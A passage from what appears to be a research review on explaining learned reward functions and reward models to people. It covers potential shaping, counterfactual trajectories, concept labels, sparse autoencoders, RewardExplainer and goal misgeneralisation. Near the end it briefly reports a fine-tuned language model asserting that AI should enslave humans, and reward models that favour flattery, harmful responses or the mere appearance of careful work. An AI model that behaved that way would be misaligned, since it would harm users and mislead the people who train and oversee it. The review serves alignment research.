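The example scenes would need to be chosen carefully, because someone picking them by hand could make the fault obvious or invisible. An automatic method such as HIGHLIGHTS, which favours scenes with large gaps in value between actions, could be just as unfair. Suppose the robot can pass close to a cyclist in one step or go round in three. With the correct weight, these options are worth −6 and −3, a gap of 3. With the mistyped weight, they are worth −1.5 and −3, a gap of 1.5. The error would therefore make the cyclist scene less likely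 to appear in the summary. Choosing scenes by the owner's priorities would avoid this, but only because the experimenters know those priorities.

The main result should be how well people distinguish correct robots from faulty ones. If an abstraction raised reliance from 60% to 80% for a correct robot and from 30% to 50% for a faulty one, average reliance would rise by 20 points, which might look like a success in a study that measured only the average. But people would be no better at telling the robots apart, since the gap would still be 30 points, and they would send out the faulty robot more often.

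Such an experiment would need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reliance from 70% to 55%, if each person made a single choice. That is more than 1,400 people across the nine main groups, compared with the 286 whom Silva and colleagues divided among eight. Having each person make several choices would reduce the number needed.

Observing several choices would also show whether the effect lasts. In the experiment by Rosenthal and Carter, the explanation's apparent effect had faded by the third map. A single trust rating taken straight after the explanation would miss such a change, as well as any surprise people felt when the robot first reached a patch of gravel.

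## Can the objective be abstracted when nobody wrote it down?

The delivery robot's objective was easy to abstract because an engineer had written a table of six named features. Many agents learn from a reward function that nobody wrote. With language models, for instance, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a developer trains a neural network, called a *reward model*, to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. The language model then learns to write answers that score well.

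The usual way to link scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability. If A scores 2 points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Only differences count, so a score of 4.8 means nothing by itself.

The network computes r from billions of parameters, none of which is labelled "polite" or "correct". Printing them all would be a direct explanation that nobody could read. A readable explanation therefore has to be an inference about what the network rewards, which may be wrong. It is still worth attempting because reward models can be biased. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence persist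 despite earlier work on them.

### Simplifying the reward without changing the best behaviour

A learned reward can look more complicated than it is, because many different reward functions call for the same behaviour. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search among these equivalents for one that is easy to read. They replace the reward r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

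where s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The *potential* Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. Whatever potential one step adds, the next step subtracts, so the total for a trajectory changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so its options keep the same order, even in a town with different streets.

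Suppose a robot has learned a reward of 1 for each step towards a charger, −1 for each step away, and an extra 10 for arriving. Let Φ be the distance to the charger, and ignore discounting. If the change in Φ is added to each reward, a step towards the charger earns 1 − 1 = 0, a step away earns −1 + 1 = 0, and the last step earns 11 − 1 = 10. The objective is therefore "reach the charger", and the rewards for individual steps only guided the robot there.

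Nobody knows the right potential Φ in advance, so a program finds it. The program starts with some potential, measures how hard the resulting reward function is to read, and adjusts the potential to reduce that difficulty. One measure of difficulty is the average size of the rewards, which favours reward functions that are close to zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth functions. The user can compare the two results and keep the more helpful one.

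Jenner and Gleave disguised simple rewards in a 10-by-10 grid by adding potentials, some of them random, and their method recovered something close to the originals. It worked much less well on rewards learned from simulated comparisons or demonstrations. In the grid, these learned rewards still looked very noisy after simplification, though they became clearly simpler in a task where a car must climb a hill. Since the method reliably removes added potentials, the remaining noise is probably error in the learned reward. An engineer would learn that something had gone wrong, but not which behaviour the learned reward encourages instead.

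Unlike grouping mud with gravel, this simplification keeps all the information about which behaviour is best. But an agent that learns by trial and error may not find the best behaviour, and potentials can make learning easier or harder, so two equivalent rewards can produce different agents. Jenner and Gleave judged the plots' readability themselves and did not test it with other people.

The method is also of little use for language models. All answers to a prompt start from the same state, so a potential shifts their total scores by the same amount. It therefore doesn't change the differences between answers, which are what a person wants explained.

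### Contrasting trajectories that score differently

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses examples of behaviour to explain a learned reward function, without changing the function. Each explanation shows two short trajectories from the same starting state and gives the average reward for each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves gets 2, which suggests that the reward function penalises swerving.

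Unlike ordinary examples, these scores can show whether a robot that goes round a puddle is avoiding a penalty of 4 or 400. If the first five steps of the detour average −1 and the five steps through the puddle average −81, the viewer can work out that the total penalty for the puddle is 5 × 80 = 400. If the trajectories differ in several ways, though, the viewer has to guess which difference affects the reward.

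A program scores candidate pairs on six criteria. The two trajectories should be short and similar but have very different rewards. The alternative should be something a sensible agent might do, start at a moment when the choice of action matters, and add something to the pairs already shown. The program tries many sequences of actions from each state along the original trajectory and keeps the pair with the best weighted total score. This took about 15 seconds per pair in a small grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building.

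Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network in place of a person. They trained it on 800 pairs and then had it predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. The network predicted rewards better when trained on pairs from the full search than on pairs from a quicker method, and far better than when trained on random pairs.

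A person would probably do worse than the stand-in, because nobody will study 800 pairs. The researchers also described each trajectory to the stand-in with 46 hand-made features, which a person may not have. Shorter trajectories barely helped the stand-in, if at all, but they may help people more, because people can keep track of only a few differences at once, as Wehner and colleagues point out. The researchers tested only one learned reward function and did not measure workload or trust.

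### Attaching human concepts to states

In both methods so far, the person has to supply the ideas. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) supplies these ideas, which it calls concepts, in advance. A concept must come from human knowledge of the task, relate to the goal and apply to many situations. In chess, "king safety" qualifies, but "knight on A4" doesn't because it has no evident connection with winning.

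They first wrote rules that label moves with concepts, such as blocking an opponent's win or making three in a row in the board game Connect 4. They then trained a network on about 3 million examples to represent moves and sentences as points in the same space, with each move close to the sentence that describes it and far from the others. When the agent makes a move, the system finds the nearest sentence, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". It found the right sentence about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

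The user study measured whether people became better players. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent with one kind of explanation or none, and then played three more. In Connect 4, 75 people were divided among five groups. Those who saw the concept sentences improved significantly more than those who saw no explanation, those who saw only the agent's next move, and those who saw the move with its estimated value. The network's sentences worked about as well as those from the hand-written rules, despite the errors.

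The Lunar Lander experiment had 105 participants in seven groups. The agent acts many times a second and nearly every action involves several concepts, so the full concept sentences were long and repetitive, and they did not help. The version that worked kept only the concepts that mattered immediately and merged repeated patterns, as in "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt". People who saw it improved significantly more than people who saw the full concept sentences (p < 0.05). Neither filtering nor merging alone produced a significant gain over the groups without concepts.

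This is some of the best evidence that condensing an explanation helps people, although the groups had only about 15 members each. It is weaker evidence that condensing helps people understand an agent's objectives, because participants were scored on their own reward in the game and could do well by learning good tactics without knowing how the agent weighs one concern against another. The study had no separate measures of workload or trust.

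The concepts also came from people who already understood the goal. In Lunar Lander, Das and colleagues took them from the game's existing reward function. In the board game, the system chooses an explanation based on what a move does to the board, without using the agent's reward. If two agents block an opponent's win, one rewarded for winning and the other for prolonging the game, both get the same explanation.

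### Naming what a language reward model rewards

Language reward models need another source of concepts, because no short set of rules covers everything a good answer might contain. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a new kind of reward model around concepts that a program discovers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward is then

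r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

where z is how active each feature is and w is its weight. GPT-4o, a language model, reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it.

This has the same form as the delivery robot's table, and a developer can change the weight for one concern without changing the others. But with Zhang and colleagues' settings, the table for the larger of their two models has 65,536 features, up to 192 of them active for any one answer. The labels can also be vague. One positively weighted feature covers scientific calculations, programming and stories "with a technical or structured theme". And because this method builds a new reward model, it can't explain one that a developer has already used. *SAFER* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to an existing reward model to find features related to safety.

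Other researchers explain the human comparisons instead of the network. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 plain-language concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets, a list about as short as the robot's table. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that users of the website LMArena tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A developer would want to know this before training on those votes. However, the comparisons don't fully determine the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models that inherited different values from the language models they started from, even when the source and amount of preference data were the same.

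Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested named concepts on people, though the preferences were the participants' own. About 900 people each made 20 choices, either between films or between actions in moral dilemmas, and a program inferred their priorities on ten named dimensions such as "emotional depth". The program's predictions were 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate when it was restricted to these dimensions than when it was restricted to ten random ones. Some participants could also reject individual inferences. For films, this made the predictions no more accurate (−0.7 points, p = 0.84), yet people clearly preferred the resulting summaries. So people may like a summary of a preference model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, even when the preferences are their own.

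### Checking an explanation by rewriting the answer

The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the thing it mentions and see whether the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this check both to test explanations and to train a language model that writes them.

Their explainer takes a prompt and two answers and lists behaviours that might explain why the reward model scored one answer higher, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". For each behaviour, another language model adds it to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scores both edited answers, and the explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. He and colleagues train the explainer to produce more explanations like those that pass, using an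 equal number of failures as bad examples.

For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct answer to the end of a better response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. Both changes are consistent with the explanation that directness raises the score, but the effect was 2.7 points in one answer and 1.3 in the other, so no single weight describes it. Some of the 2.7-point rise may also have come from the added sentence making the muddled answer more clearly correct.

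The table shows results for one of the three reward models, with three explanations for each of 300 new pairs of answers. The first row shows an older method that uses a fixed list of attributes, from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024).

| Source of explanations | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
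| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer before feedback | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| RewardExplainer after feedback | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Feedback from the reward model made a large difference, but only 38% to 48% of the final explanations passed both tests across the three reward models and three versions of the explainer. The edits may have caused some failures, although two language models rated their quality above 9 out of 10 in a separate check.

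A more lenient test would have missed these failures. He and colleagues also asked a language model which of the two answers better matched each explanation, and its choice agreed with the reward model's 82% to 92% of the time. But an explanation can easily describe a real difference between the answers that had no effect on their scores.

The explanations can still expose faults. One prompt asked for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The reward model gave 4.8 to an answer of 24 with detailed working and 2.4 to a bare answer of 4. Removing the working cut the first score by 3.6, so the model was evidently rewarding the appearance of careful work.

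To abstract the whole objective, He and colleagues merged similar explanations of single pairs into general ones, such as a preference for friendly, validating language. They used six suspicious patterns to create new training data for the reward models. This raised two models' scores on a test of resistance to superficial tricks from 70.2 to 77.8 and 78.7, while the same amount of ordinary data raised them to 74.8 and 76.2. A third model barely changed. The general patterns are therefore useful for repairing reward models, but the pass rates in the table are for explanations of single pairs and don't measure how well a person could predict new scores from the merged list.

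All these measures come from reward models and language models. They don't show whether a person who reads the list understands the reward model, how much effort that takes, or whether the list leads them to trust the system appropriately.

### When the reward model is not what the agent pursues

Developers can at least measure how far an abstraction misstates the reward model, because they can use the reward model to score as many answers as they like. They can also measure how much accuracy a shorter explanation loses. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) applies this approach to a neural network that grades essays. A complicated model built on named features reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in the grades, but summaries in terms of a few broader ideas were less faithful. High average agreement can still mislead. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025)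 found simple stand-ins that closely matched a network's outputs but missed what made the network better than a simple model.

The other error can occur even if the abstraction is perfect. Suppose the delivery robot learns its policy in a town where every charger stands next to a red kiosk. Its reward function gives 3.5 for recharging and nothing for kiosks. A robot that has learned to seek red kiosks will receive the same reward there as one that has learned to seek chargers, so training won't favour either. In a town where the red kiosks have no chargers beside them, the kiosk-seeking robot will drive to a kiosk and run out of power.

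An owner who had read "recharging, +3.5" would not have expected this. The table is a complete and correct direct explanation, so abstraction didn't cause the surprise. Both robots trained on the same reward function, so any explanation derived from that function alone must be the same for both, however detailed, well grouped or clearly worded it is. The robots differ in what they learned, which shows only in their behaviour away from the training town or in the workings of their policies.

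Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* or a failure of *inner alignment*, although *Reward Function Design*, a forum post that serves as a glossary, warns that some of these terms have conflicting definitions. The gap limits the starting assumption that the reward function is, for practical purposes, the agent's objective. The assumption holds for a robot that calculates its best route from the reward function each time it sets off. It is less reliable for an agent that, like a language model, used the reward function only during training and now acts on what it learned then.

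Experiments on language models suggest that what a model learns can differ greatly from what it was trained on. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a model that asserted that AI should enslave humans after developers had fine-tuned it to write insecure code. An accurate description of the training task would not have led a reader to expect that. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compared reward models and language models built on the same networks and trained on the same 1,000 preference pairs. The reward models favoured harmful responses far more often than any of the language models did. This evidence is indirect, because the language models learned from the pairs and not from the reward models' scores, and the two kinds of model needed different measures of preference. But it shows that a reward model and a language model can learn different preferences from the same comparisons.

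Some explanation methods assume there is no gap between what the reward model scores highly and what the language model has learned. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces a bad response back to the training comparisons that could have caused it, assuming that the reward model must have scored the response highly if the language model wrote it. If the language model has learned something else, the method will find comparisons that had nothing to do with the fault. RewardExplainer's tests don't address the gap either, because they would give the same results whatever a language model trained on the reward model's scores had learned.

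The experiments that tested reward explanations with people did not include this gap between the reward and what the agent does. Sanneman and colleagues, for example, scored participants' routes against the best route under a known reward function, so knowing the reward was enough to get the right answer. With a trained agent, someone could understand the reward perfectly and still predict the agent's route incorrectly.
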